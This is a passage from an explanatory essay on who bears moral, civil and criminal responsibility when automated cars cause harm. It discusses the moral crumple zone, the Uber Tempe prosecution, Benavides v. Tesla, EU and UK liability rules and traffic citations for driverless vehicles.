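Matthias himself has looked for ways to manage the gap. According to its abstract, *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple. That is a different problem from the one in his original article, because a company that can afford to ignore the rules may be fully responsible and still never be held to account.

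A harm is nobody's moral responsibility only if no one could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, even after careful testing and sensible checks on how the parts worked together, and no one ignored an earlier warning. Such cases surely happen. Matthias mentions a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because the radio signals take too long, and nobody thinks the loss is his fault.

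None of the four documented cases clearly meets these conditions. Uber knew about jaywalkers, and Tesla knew that drivers could switch on Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Waymo could foresee that a remote assistant would sometimes give a wrong answer. The dragging in San Francisco most plausibly qualifies, because it took several errors in a row, but too little is public about what Cruise's engineers knew beforehand to be sure.

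Even a real gap in responsibility may not last. Once a car has hurt someone in a new way, its developer can foresee the next such injury. This is less reassuring for learned models, whose failures may not fall into clear categories. A developer might know from testing roughly how often its cars will seriously injure someone, without being able to foresee how. It would still have chosen to impose that risk on everyone near its cars, and would have to justify that choice.

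## Why does blame often fall on the person nearest the crash?

Uber's engineers and managers made several of the decisions that led to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, partly because she had been using her phone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish sees a wider pattern in which people blame whoever was at the controls of an automated system, even if that person controlled little of what it did.

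### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can end up protecting a machine in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure while the technology keeps its reputation. This can happen whether or not anyone intends it. She developed the idea from a nuclear accident and an aviation accident.

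On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct gauge for the water in the reactor, so they relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

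Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish objects that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when they tested valves. Designers had built a control room that misled its operators. These were human errors too, but in her experience the phrase usually refers to operators, not designers.

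Her other example is the crash of Air France flight 447, whose computers switched control to the pilots when ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The cockpit's design made their confusion worse. One pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The nose rose so steeply that the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

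Elish also says that the pilots at first had enough knowledge and time to recover, so some of the blame they got was fair. But news reports put that blame near the top and mentioned only much later that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up. The company had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Some machines fail without creating a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the screen showed that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had. The technicians could not have known this, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame when an accident gets publicity immediately, when they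 seem to have been able to act, and when the machine did what its designers intended.

That hypothesis is plausible, but it is based on a handful of cases that she picked, and we can't use it to estimate how often blame goes to the wrong person. To judge whether blame was misplaced, we also need a view of how much the operator deserved, which we can't get from newspaper headlines.

One of Elish's examples from the road is weaker. Google reported that human drivers had caused all 12 accidents involving its test cars between May 2010 and May 2015. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* points out that ten of these were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that Google's cars may have driven more slowly or cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, in which case those drivers took the blame for a misunderstanding. But she allows that rear-end collisions may just be common on those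 streets. A driver who follows too closely is also usually at fault, whatever the car in front is doing.

### Autopilots, cruise control and a speeding ticket

Elish and Hwang found in an earlier history of aviation, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), that responsibility stayed with people even as machines took over more of their work. A 1916 newspaper headline called one new stabilising device "foolproof". In 1947 a preset program flew an American military plane across the Atlantic while most of the crew played cards or read. Even so, the designers of such systems mostly didn't take more of the blame when planes crashed.

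A federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and Elish and Hwang show how far courts have extended that responsibility. In one case from the 1970s, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The court blamed the pilot for leaving off the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In an earlier case, a passenger plane had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The autopilot's manufacturer won because its manual warned about the switch.

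Manufacturers do sometimes lose in court. An appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft maker Piper after evidence that the autopilot was on and had malfunctioned. But a crash often destroys that kind of evidence, and pilot error is then the easiest explanation for everyone else to accept.

The way regulators approve autopilots makes this more likely. US guidance allows a pilot three seconds to respond after recognising a fault while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang know of no study that supports these figures. The guidance is for smaller aircraft than the Airbus that Air France lost, but the problem is general. If an autopilot meets its standard and the plane crashes anyway, the pilot is the only part of the system left that could have failed. Even the one-second allowance is five times as long as the warning Uber's software gave Vasquez.

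Cruise control reached American drivers in the 1958 Chrysler Imperial and soon led to a similar dispute. Police in New Jersey caught Milton Packin driving at 69 mph in a 50 mph zone. He said that his cruise control had been repaired early that morning and that he had set it to 50, but the car "took off". On appeal, he argued that he had not been driving because the device controlled the car's speed.

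Labrecque (1969), writing for a three-judge court in *State v. Packin*, said that a motorist who hands a task to an automatic device is still driving and is "no less responsible" if the device fails. It made no difference that Packin hadn't meant to speed.

The ruling is narrower than it first sounds. Packin's lawyer cited a Minnesota case in which a driver went through a flashing signal after his brakes failed without warning. Labrecque replied that the Minnesota driver had no chance to correct the fault, whereas Packin only had to touch his brake pedal. This reasoning makes a driver responsible for a device he could have overridden, but leaves open whether he is responsible when he couldn't override it.

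Blaming a driver who could have stepped in seems fair with cruise control, which does one thing and has a speedometer beside it. When a system does nearly all the driving, it is much harder to tell whether someone could have stepped in. A Quartz article describes a perverse incentive for designers, who could give drivers just enough control for courts to find the drivers at fault. The article has no evidence that any company has done this deliberately, but a company can get the same legal benefit from a steering wheel and a warning in the manual without planning it.

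### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

Within days of the crash in Tempe, television channels were replaying footage of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. The city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and that she would not rule out charges against the backup driver. Elish observes that news coverage soon focused on Vasquez as the cause. Two months passed before the NTSB's preliminary report described what had gone wrong in the software.

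The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had previously worked with Uber, so the decision about whether to charge the company went to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) stated that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation.

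After clearing Uber, Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County because there was no longer a conflict of interest. This let the office that had worked with Uber decide whether to charge Uber's employee. That doesn't show that the office treated the employee unfairly. But without Polk's reasons for clearing Uber, outsiders can't tell whether she thought the company had done nothing criminal, the law made it too hard to charge a company, or the evidence was too weak.

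Polk also thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately. She recommended that an expert work out what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, and when. She did not say whether this analysis would help or hurt Vasquez, but much of the public had already formed a view of Vasquez from the video.

Maricopa County later charged the backup driver with negligent homicide, a felony that carried at least a year in prison, according to 3 News Now's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completes probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

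Only Vasquez was convicted, though Uber also faced consequences. Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state, and Fortune (2019) reports that it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme.

### Did she deserve the blame?

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber paid her to watch because everyone involved knew that the software might fail. A poster in the company's garage showed a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait", according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*. Her brakes and steering worked, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause.

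These facts make Vasquez a poor fit for Elish's idea in one respect, because a moral crumple zone is someone with limited control and Vasquez could have stopped the car at any time. She only had to look ahead, whereas the Air France pilots had to make sense of contradictory alarms.

Her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at. They said the television show was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If that is true, she was still looking away from the road, but partly because of her employer. No jury decided the point, because she pleaded guilty.

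One of the lawyers, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the judge that after Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Elish cites research showing that pilots become less aware of their situation as automation increases, and that people do poorly when they suddenly have to take over in an emergency. Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, complains that the Tempe police ignored this research, and that the NTSB discussed the problem at length but reached a conclusion that contradicted its own analysis.

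The last complaint goes a little too far. It is consistent to say that supervisors of automated cars tend to lose attention and that this supervisor lost it for a worse reason than most. A night guard who dozes off from tiredness has a better excuse than one who was watching television. But the research counts heavily against Uber, because the company could have predicted that some of its operators would lose attention, and it still left them to work alone.

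Blaming Vasquez also does not reduce the blame that others deserve. She could be fully responsible for looking away, and so could Uber's managers for relying on one person to keep watching. The prosecution may well have been justified, but nobody had to defend the braking delay or the staffing cut before a judge who could have punished them for it. In that respect, Elish's metaphor does describe what happened.

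### What experiments have found

Studies suggest that ordinary people also tend to blame the person nearest the crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. In 2022, Niek Beckers and colleagues reported that people blamed drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

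In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) review later work in which people still blame the occupants when the car drives itself entirely. In one study, participants held occupants responsible even though the occupants had no direct control, partly because participants thought they should have foreseen the possibility of harm. Porter used philosophical argument to reach a similar view of Jacinta, the passenger whose car hit a child.

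Other results seem to point the opposite way. In a study by Li and colleagues, people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when an automated car caused it than when a person did. Zhai and colleagues found that the more automated the vehicle, the less responsibility people gave to the human, partly because they thought the human had less control.

These findings can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Li's team compared a crash caused by an automated car with one caused by a person. The manufacturer gets more blame in the first case, since people rarely blame it when a human driver causes a crash. Awad's team compared the driver with the car in the same crash. Both results hold if automation shifts some blame from the driver to the manufacturer, but reduces the driver's blame less than the driver's control. Someone who used to do all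 the driving and now does a tenth of it might still get half the blame.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi's own survey suggests that a person's job matters too. They asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine an ambulance so highly automated that the crew need not touch the wheel or pedals. They then asked who would be most responsible for a crash, on an ordinary trip and on an emergency call:

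| Most responsible | Ordinary trip | Emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 (61.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 (23.5%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 (14.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |

The 18 people who chose the crew both times gave it, on average, about 85% of the responsibility. The respondents trusted the ambulance less on emergency calls, but 30 of the 34 named the same party for both kinds of trip. So their judgements about blame did not simply follow their doubts about the technology.

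The respondents were 34 people from one station, only one of whom had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle, so the percentages could easily be different elsewhere. They were also judging people like themselves, and one might expect them to go easy on the crew, which makes the result more interesting. They may have been thinking of a professional duty to keep patients and other road users safe, which remains even when the vehicle steers itself. One respondent said they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

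People seem to blame someone partly for having control, partly for being able to foresee harm, and partly for having been given the job of preventing it. Vasquez had all three, whereas a passenger in a self-driving taxi has almost none. People who blame the passenger probably think that anyone who gets into a self-driving car should know it might hurt someone.

### A maker in the user's seat

Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained safety drivers to take over from the software. In the autumn of 2025 he was taking his children through a residential part of the San Francisco Bay Area in his Tesla, using Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. During a turn the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. The children were unhurt,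 but he had a concussion.

In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay in The Atlantic, Krikorian (2026) applies Elish's term to himself because, after the software had driven for three years without trouble, the insurance report had his name on it. He first used the system only on highways, where he thought it made sense, then tried it on a local road and got into the habit. His hands were on the wheel when things went wrong, but he writes that drivers need five to eight seconds to fully understand the road again after an automated system hands back control, and he had far less.

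He knew more about these systems than nearly any other customer, and it didn't help him much. That is good evidence against the idea that better-informed users would solve the problem. His knowledge also makes him harder to excuse than an ordinary owner, since he understood the danger and chose to use the system on streets he had first thought unsuitable for it.

His essay doesn't establish what caused the crash. His memory is hazy, some of the account comes from his son, and he admits he doesn't know whether Tesla's software was at fault. He might have made things worse by turning the wheel. Tesla's records might show the cause, but he says drivers who ask for their data sometimes receive only fragments, while the company can use the same records to blame them. After a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, Tesla announced that its logs showed the driver, who had about six seconds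 to react, had taken no action.

Prosecutors have also blamed the driver. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes it as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

### Are remote assistants next?

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat to blame, so the nearest human may be a remote assistant. In Austin, one such assistant wrongly told a Waymo taxi that a school bus had no active signals. The assistant fits Elish's description quite well, because they had only a camera view, the taxi used their answer as its makers had designed it to, and the mistake could easily be reported as "human error."

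So far, though, there is little evidence that blame is moving to these workers. The federal inquiries into the school bus incidents are about Waymo, and the experiments described above covered drivers, occupants and manufacturers. Remote assistants are also much less visible than Vasquez was. No footage of the Austin assistant's face has played on television, and the company that employs the assistant also runs the car.

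If someone died after a remote assistant gave a car a wrong one-word answer, prosecutors would have a log of the question, the answer and the name of the person who gave it. But several teams might have shared the decision to let one answer set a car moving. Some assistants would deserve blame, as a guard who watches television on duty does. To judge that fairly, a court would need to know how clear the picture was, how many cars the assistant was covering, and whether the screen offered "I can't tell" as an answer.

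## Who pays the injured person?

The man whose hip the hypothetical taxi broke needs money for treatment and lost wages, even if nobody deserves blame. A criminal conviction doesn't pay for these. He could sue for negligence or over a defective product, and in some countries he could claim from an insurer that pays first and recovers the money later. The route he takes determines what he has to prove and how much it matters that the engineer chose the 0.8 three years earlier.

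### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that someone owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. Employers are generally liable when their employees do their jobs carelessly, so the injured person can sue the company without finding the engineer who programmed the car, even if the engineer has left.

A court would judge her choice by what a careful engineer would have known at the time, so that part of his claim would probably fail if good test data supported 0.8. The court could judge the company's later releases by what the company knew by then, and the thirty near misses would count heavily against the company.

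The duty to update is less clear when the company has sold the car. In many American states a manufacturer must warn buyers about dangers it discovers after a sale, but courts have rarely required it to improve a product that was reasonably safe when sold. Those rules developed around machines that the maker could no longer reach. The law is largely unsettled on how far the duty goes when a company can change every car overnight.

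### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In its order in the Key Largo case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out what a plaintiff must prove there: the product had a defect, the defect already existed when the product left the manufacturer, and it caused the injury. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design:

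- **Consumer expectations:** the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it as intended, or in a way the manufacturer could foresee.
- **Risk and utility:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe.

The man would do better with the second test, since few people have any expectation about half a second of braking. He could offer 0.6 as the alternative design. The developer would reply that 0.6 caused more false alarms, and both sides would need engineers to tell the jury which number would lead to fewer injuries. The developer might also argue that strict liability doesn't apply to it, because the rule covers companies that supply products and it keeps its taxis and sells only rides.

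A Florida statute requires juries to consider the state of the art "at the time of manufacture, not at the time of injury". This protects a company from being judged in hindsight. It is broader than a defence that nobody could have known about the risk, since a carmaker that knew about a danger can still argue that nobody had a better design yet. Neither argument would help the taxi company much, because it knew what 0.8 would do and could have entered 0.6 instead.

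Claims also have deadlines. Florida gives a family two years to sue over a wrongful death, and the Benavides family sued Tesla on 22 April 2021, three days before that period ended. Florida also bars most product claims when the harm occurs more than 12 years after the first buyer received the product, so someone hit by a 13-year-old car could have no product claim. Neither period starts when an engineer makes a design decision, so the age of the 0.8 would not by itself bar the man's claim.

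### Benavides v. Tesla

The fullest test of these rules so far is the case over a crash in Key Largo, where a Tesla on Autopilot ran off the end of a road while its driver, George McGee, reached for his phone. Marquette Law School notes that in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. The Key Largo trial was the first in which the victims were bystanders.

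Neima Benavides, representing the estate of Naibel Benavides Leon, and the injured Dillon Angulo made four claims against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial. The remaining two, defective design and failure to warn, were strict-liability claims. The plaintiffs challenged three parts of the design, and Tesla (2025) defended each in a motion after the trial.

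The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Cadillac already did this with its own system, and in 2017 the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers. Tesla answered that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and that only the Cadillac had this restriction, because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

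One issue was whether the driver, McGee, was paying attention. He had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months of owning the car. A strikeout disabled Autopilot after he ignored its warnings, but he could clear it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, said that Tesla could have disabled the steering feature for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla replied that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and that only four cars at the time used a camera to watch the driver.

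*Warning and braking.* The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Tesla explained that the car detected them in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not control the car. It said emergency brakes in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator.

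Tesla's defence seems strongest on the braking, where it says no car then on sale would have stopped, and weakest on not limiting Autopilot to suitable roads. The technology to do so existed, and the NTSB had recommended it about two years before McGee bought his car. Most carmakers hadn't adopted the limit, which is some evidence that Tesla's design was reasonable, but a whole industry can be slow to add a useful safeguard.

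Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to show. Their other main expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. But a defect only has to be a substantial cause of an injury, not the sole or main one. McGee had testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision, and Bloom left causation to the jury.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.57 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

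McGee's share of the losses was about $86 million. Florida generally doesn't make one wrongdoer pay another's share, and McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum. Unless he was very rich or very well insured, the plaintiffs will never receive most of that money.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, which she said the evidence "more than supports" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In September the plaintiffs told that court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, more than seven years after the crash, Tesla was still asking the judges to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

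The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the rest. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that Florida reserves them for intentional misconduct or for gross negligence comparable to manslaughter. It also argues that Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the court multiplies Tesla's own share, the cap is about $128 million. The plaintiffs would multiply the full $129 million, which would leave the $200 million untouched. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement for the cap. Leaving interest aside, the possible results include:

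| If the appeals court... | Tesla owes |
|---|---|
| upholds the whole judgment | $242.57 million |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| limits punitive damages to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| removes punitive damages | $42.57 million |
| finds Tesla not liable | nothing |

The Washington Legal Foundation warns that large awards will discourage carmakers from adding safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, and one verdict can't show which is larger. The warning is a stronger argument against unpredictable punitive damages than against making Tesla pay for a third of the harm.

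### The EU's new product rules

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. Several of its provisions deal directly with decisions made long before a crash:

- **Software:** Software is a product in its own right, so its developer can be liable even if another company built the car. "Putting into service" includes a company's first commercial use of its own product, which makes it hard for a taxi developer to argue that it sells only rides.
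- **Date:** A court normally judges the product as it was when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of it afterwards, for instance through updates, the court looks at the moment when that control ended.
- **Updates:** A manufacturer that controls the software can't escape liability by showing that the defect arrived in a later update, or arose because it failed to supply an update needed for safety.
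- **Unknown risks:** A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at the start or while it had control. Member states may remove this defence.
- **Evidence:** Once the injured person has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumptions:** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that one is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.
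- **Time limits:** The injured person has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Claims generally end ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts the longer period again.

The rule about control matters most for the man hit by the taxi, because a company that shipped forty releases after its engineer left could not ask the court to judge only the car it first put on the road. The presumptions would also help him, but they don't guarantee an explanation, because the company could withhold its records, let the court presume that the car was defective, and pay.

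The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. Injured people's rights may still vary from country to country, particularly where a state removes the defence for unknown risks.

### Insurance that pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect, but may get less if partly at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the developer.

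The man with the broken hip would have to show that the taxi was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. He could ignore the 0.8 threshold. The insurer would have to argue about it to get its money back, but it is much better placed to do so because it can afford experts and, if it covers a thousand similar taxis, may notice a pattern that no single victim could see.

Under the Act, an insurer may refuse to pay for an owner's injuries if he failed to install an update that he should have known was critical for safety. It must still pay an injured bystander, but may be able to recover that money from the owner.

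Probably none of this covers the supervised robotaxis now in London. Uber and the British developer Wayve began offering rides there on 3 September 2026, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. Under the Act, a vehicle is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), a law firm's article, concludes that the safety driver appears to rule out this kind of claim. It adds that the answer depends on the driver's duties and the vehicle's operating mode, not just on whether someone is in the seat.

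If that is right, a pedestrian hit by one of these taxis would have to bring an ordinary claim. She might sue the safety driver for failing to step in, and Britain's compulsory motor insurance would normally cover that claim. But if the software made the car swerve too suddenly for any driver to correct, she might have to prove that the software was defective. People near a car that still needs supervision would then have weaker protection than people near one that doesn't. Britain's 2024 Act should bring a fuller system for driverless vehicles, but the government doesn't plan to have all the regulations in place until late 2027.

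In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes, even without fault, and must insure against them. According to Legal Reader, Florida treats an active driving system as the operator of a fully autonomous vehicle and requires $1 million of liability cover. Florida's rules don't settle who was at fault, and $1 million is less than 1% of the losses the jury found in the Tesla case.

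### Judging the computer as a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and the safety engineer Philip Koopman propose a simpler rule for negligence claims. They would treat the software as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same care as a human driver. If the computer driver drove in a way that a careful person would not have, it was negligent and its manufacturer pays. Victims could still bring product claims.

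Under this rule, jurors could use their own experience of driving, without understanding the code, to decide whether a careful driver would have set off again after the collision, as the Cruise taxi did. The victim would also not have to argue over whether the engineers acted reasonably years earlier, since only the driving matters.

The taxi case is less favourable to the proposal. A careful human might take a second or more to react to a man stepping out from between two vans. The taxi lost only half a second by waiting for 0.8, so it may still have braked sooner than a person would have. In that case the man would lose his claim under the human standard, even if braking at 0.6 would have saved his hip with little downside. Computers can look in every direction at once and never get tired, and a developer held only to a human standard can waste some of that advantage.

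A human driver with thirty years of safe driving still has to pay for the one crash she causes through carelessness. Developers may object that their cars will sometimes make mistakes no human would make, even if they crash less often overall, but it isn't obvious why a company should get better terms than that driver. Negligence law judges what people do against an outside standard, however hard they were trying, which weakens the objection that software can't be careless because it has no mind.

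### Settlements, experts and arbitration

Fortune (2025) reports that many cases like Benavides had ended in a dismissal or a settlement before trial. Tesla settled one of them, over the death of a driver named Huang, for an undisclosed sum just before trial. Huang's Tesla had hit a highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. The Benavides plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused. If Tesla had accepted, they would have been paid sooner, and no jury would have judged Autopilot's design.

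In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, a published discussion (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Koopman warns that a company may find it cheaper to settle claims over a few deaths than to change a design. He adds that companies often underestimate how frequently the harm will happen and how it will affect their reputation. Having to pay more per death would make the design change more attractive, but only if someone at the company compares the two costs honestly.

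The cost of expert evidence keeps smaller claims out of court. Florida plaintiffs must prove a design defect through expert testimony, and Tesla argues in its motion that the whole Benavides case fails without Moore and Cummings. Suppose the man with the broken hip has a claim worth $150,000, and his lawyer expects to spend $200,000 on engineers who can analyse the taxi's software. Few lawyers would take the case, however strong it was. He would probably do better under British insurance or the EU's presumptions, or by arguing that a careful driver would have braked.

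If the taxi's terms of service require arbitration, the passenger may have to take her case to an arbitrator. Other victims might never see the decision and could not rely on it as precedent. The man in the road can go to court. The EU directive stops companies from using contracts to exclude or limit the liability to injured people that it imposes, though that doesn't by itself prohibit arbitration.

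### Does payment close the gap?

For the most part, an injured person can get medical bills paid without anyone finding the absent programmers, and that is a considerable achievement. A British insurer can pay the man without knowing that the 0.8 exists.

But compensation often comes without an explanation. Even in the Tesla case, the jury awarded $200 million to punish the company without identifying which decision it was punishing or who made it. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury fails, which makes most sense if nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted.

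The lawsuit still produced explanations that a quick payment would not have. Tesla had to explain publicly why it let Autopilot run on that road, why it checked drivers' hands rather than their eyes, and why the car collected data about a parked vehicle without braking for it. To get similar answers about the 0.8, the man with the broken hip might have to turn down a reasonable offer, find someone to pay for the experts and wait years for a trial.

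## Who can be punished or made to change the software?

Police and regulators can act before anyone is hurt, while a lawsuit usually begins afterward. They can also do things a civil court rarely does, such as taking a whole fleet off the road. Most of their powers apply to the company, and punishing one of the people who programmed the car is much harder.

### Who gets the traffic ticket

Denver's police cannot ticket a driverless taxi for running a red light. They explain in CBS Colorado's *Denver police can't issue traffic citations to autonomous vehicles* that when a car has no driver, there "currently isn't a mechanism within state law for issuing a citation". The city can still give the car a parking ticket.

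Colorado's 2017 law on self-driving vehicles allows a driving system on the road if it can obey every traffic law that applies to it. That condition doesn't settle who gets the ticket when the system breaks a law anyway. The gap is narrow, because a pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi could still sue. Sheila Lieder, a state legislator, is looking at new rules.

Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of the driving system counts as the operator for the purposes of traffic law, even if the owner is nowhere near the car. Companies that run driverless vehicles commercially now also need the state's authorisation, and the holder can be held responsible for violations. A first offence of passing a stopped school bus carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. That might make a human driver more careful, but it is trivial for a company with thousands of taxis, so the state's power to suspend the authorisation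 matters far more.

California has used a different method since 1 July 2026. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as a way for police to "cite AV companies for moving violations".

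The notice is weaker than an ordinary ticket. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it records an alleged violation but creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest what happened. Neither the statute nor the DMV's regulation on notices sets a fine. Before the regulations were ready, the trucking magazine Land Line reported critics' complaints that the legislation didn't specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to pass it on.

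The regulations address part of that complaint. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's driving was dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, so the department depends on the company to forward it.

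The department decides what happens next. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules for commercial services, it can demand camera footage and a record of the steering and braking commands. It can also ask the company to identify every incident of the same type, the software version involved and what the company has done about it. A notice from one officer about one incident could therefore reveal a fault in the whole fleet. But the rules don't set a number of notices that automatically triggers a penalty, as points on a human driver's licence eventually do.

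A notice would not fix the hypothetical taxi's 0.8 threshold, because waiting an extra half second to brake isn't a traffic offence that an officer could see from the kerb.

### Could a prosecutor charge the programmer?

No prosecutor appears to have charged a programmer over a crash caused by a driving system. In the Tempe case, prosecutors cleared Uber and charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Bo (2022), in *Are programmers in or ‘out of’ control?*, treats that outcome as typical of a tendency to look for responsibility among users, and asks what it would take to convict a programmer instead.

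The likely charges are manslaughter and negligent homicide. Bo takes her definitions from the Model Penal Code, a template many American states have drawn on. Someone is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial risk of causing death, and negligent if she should have noticed such a risk but didn't. The Code also requires her carelessness to be a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do, so an ordinary mistake that would lose a civil case isn't enough.

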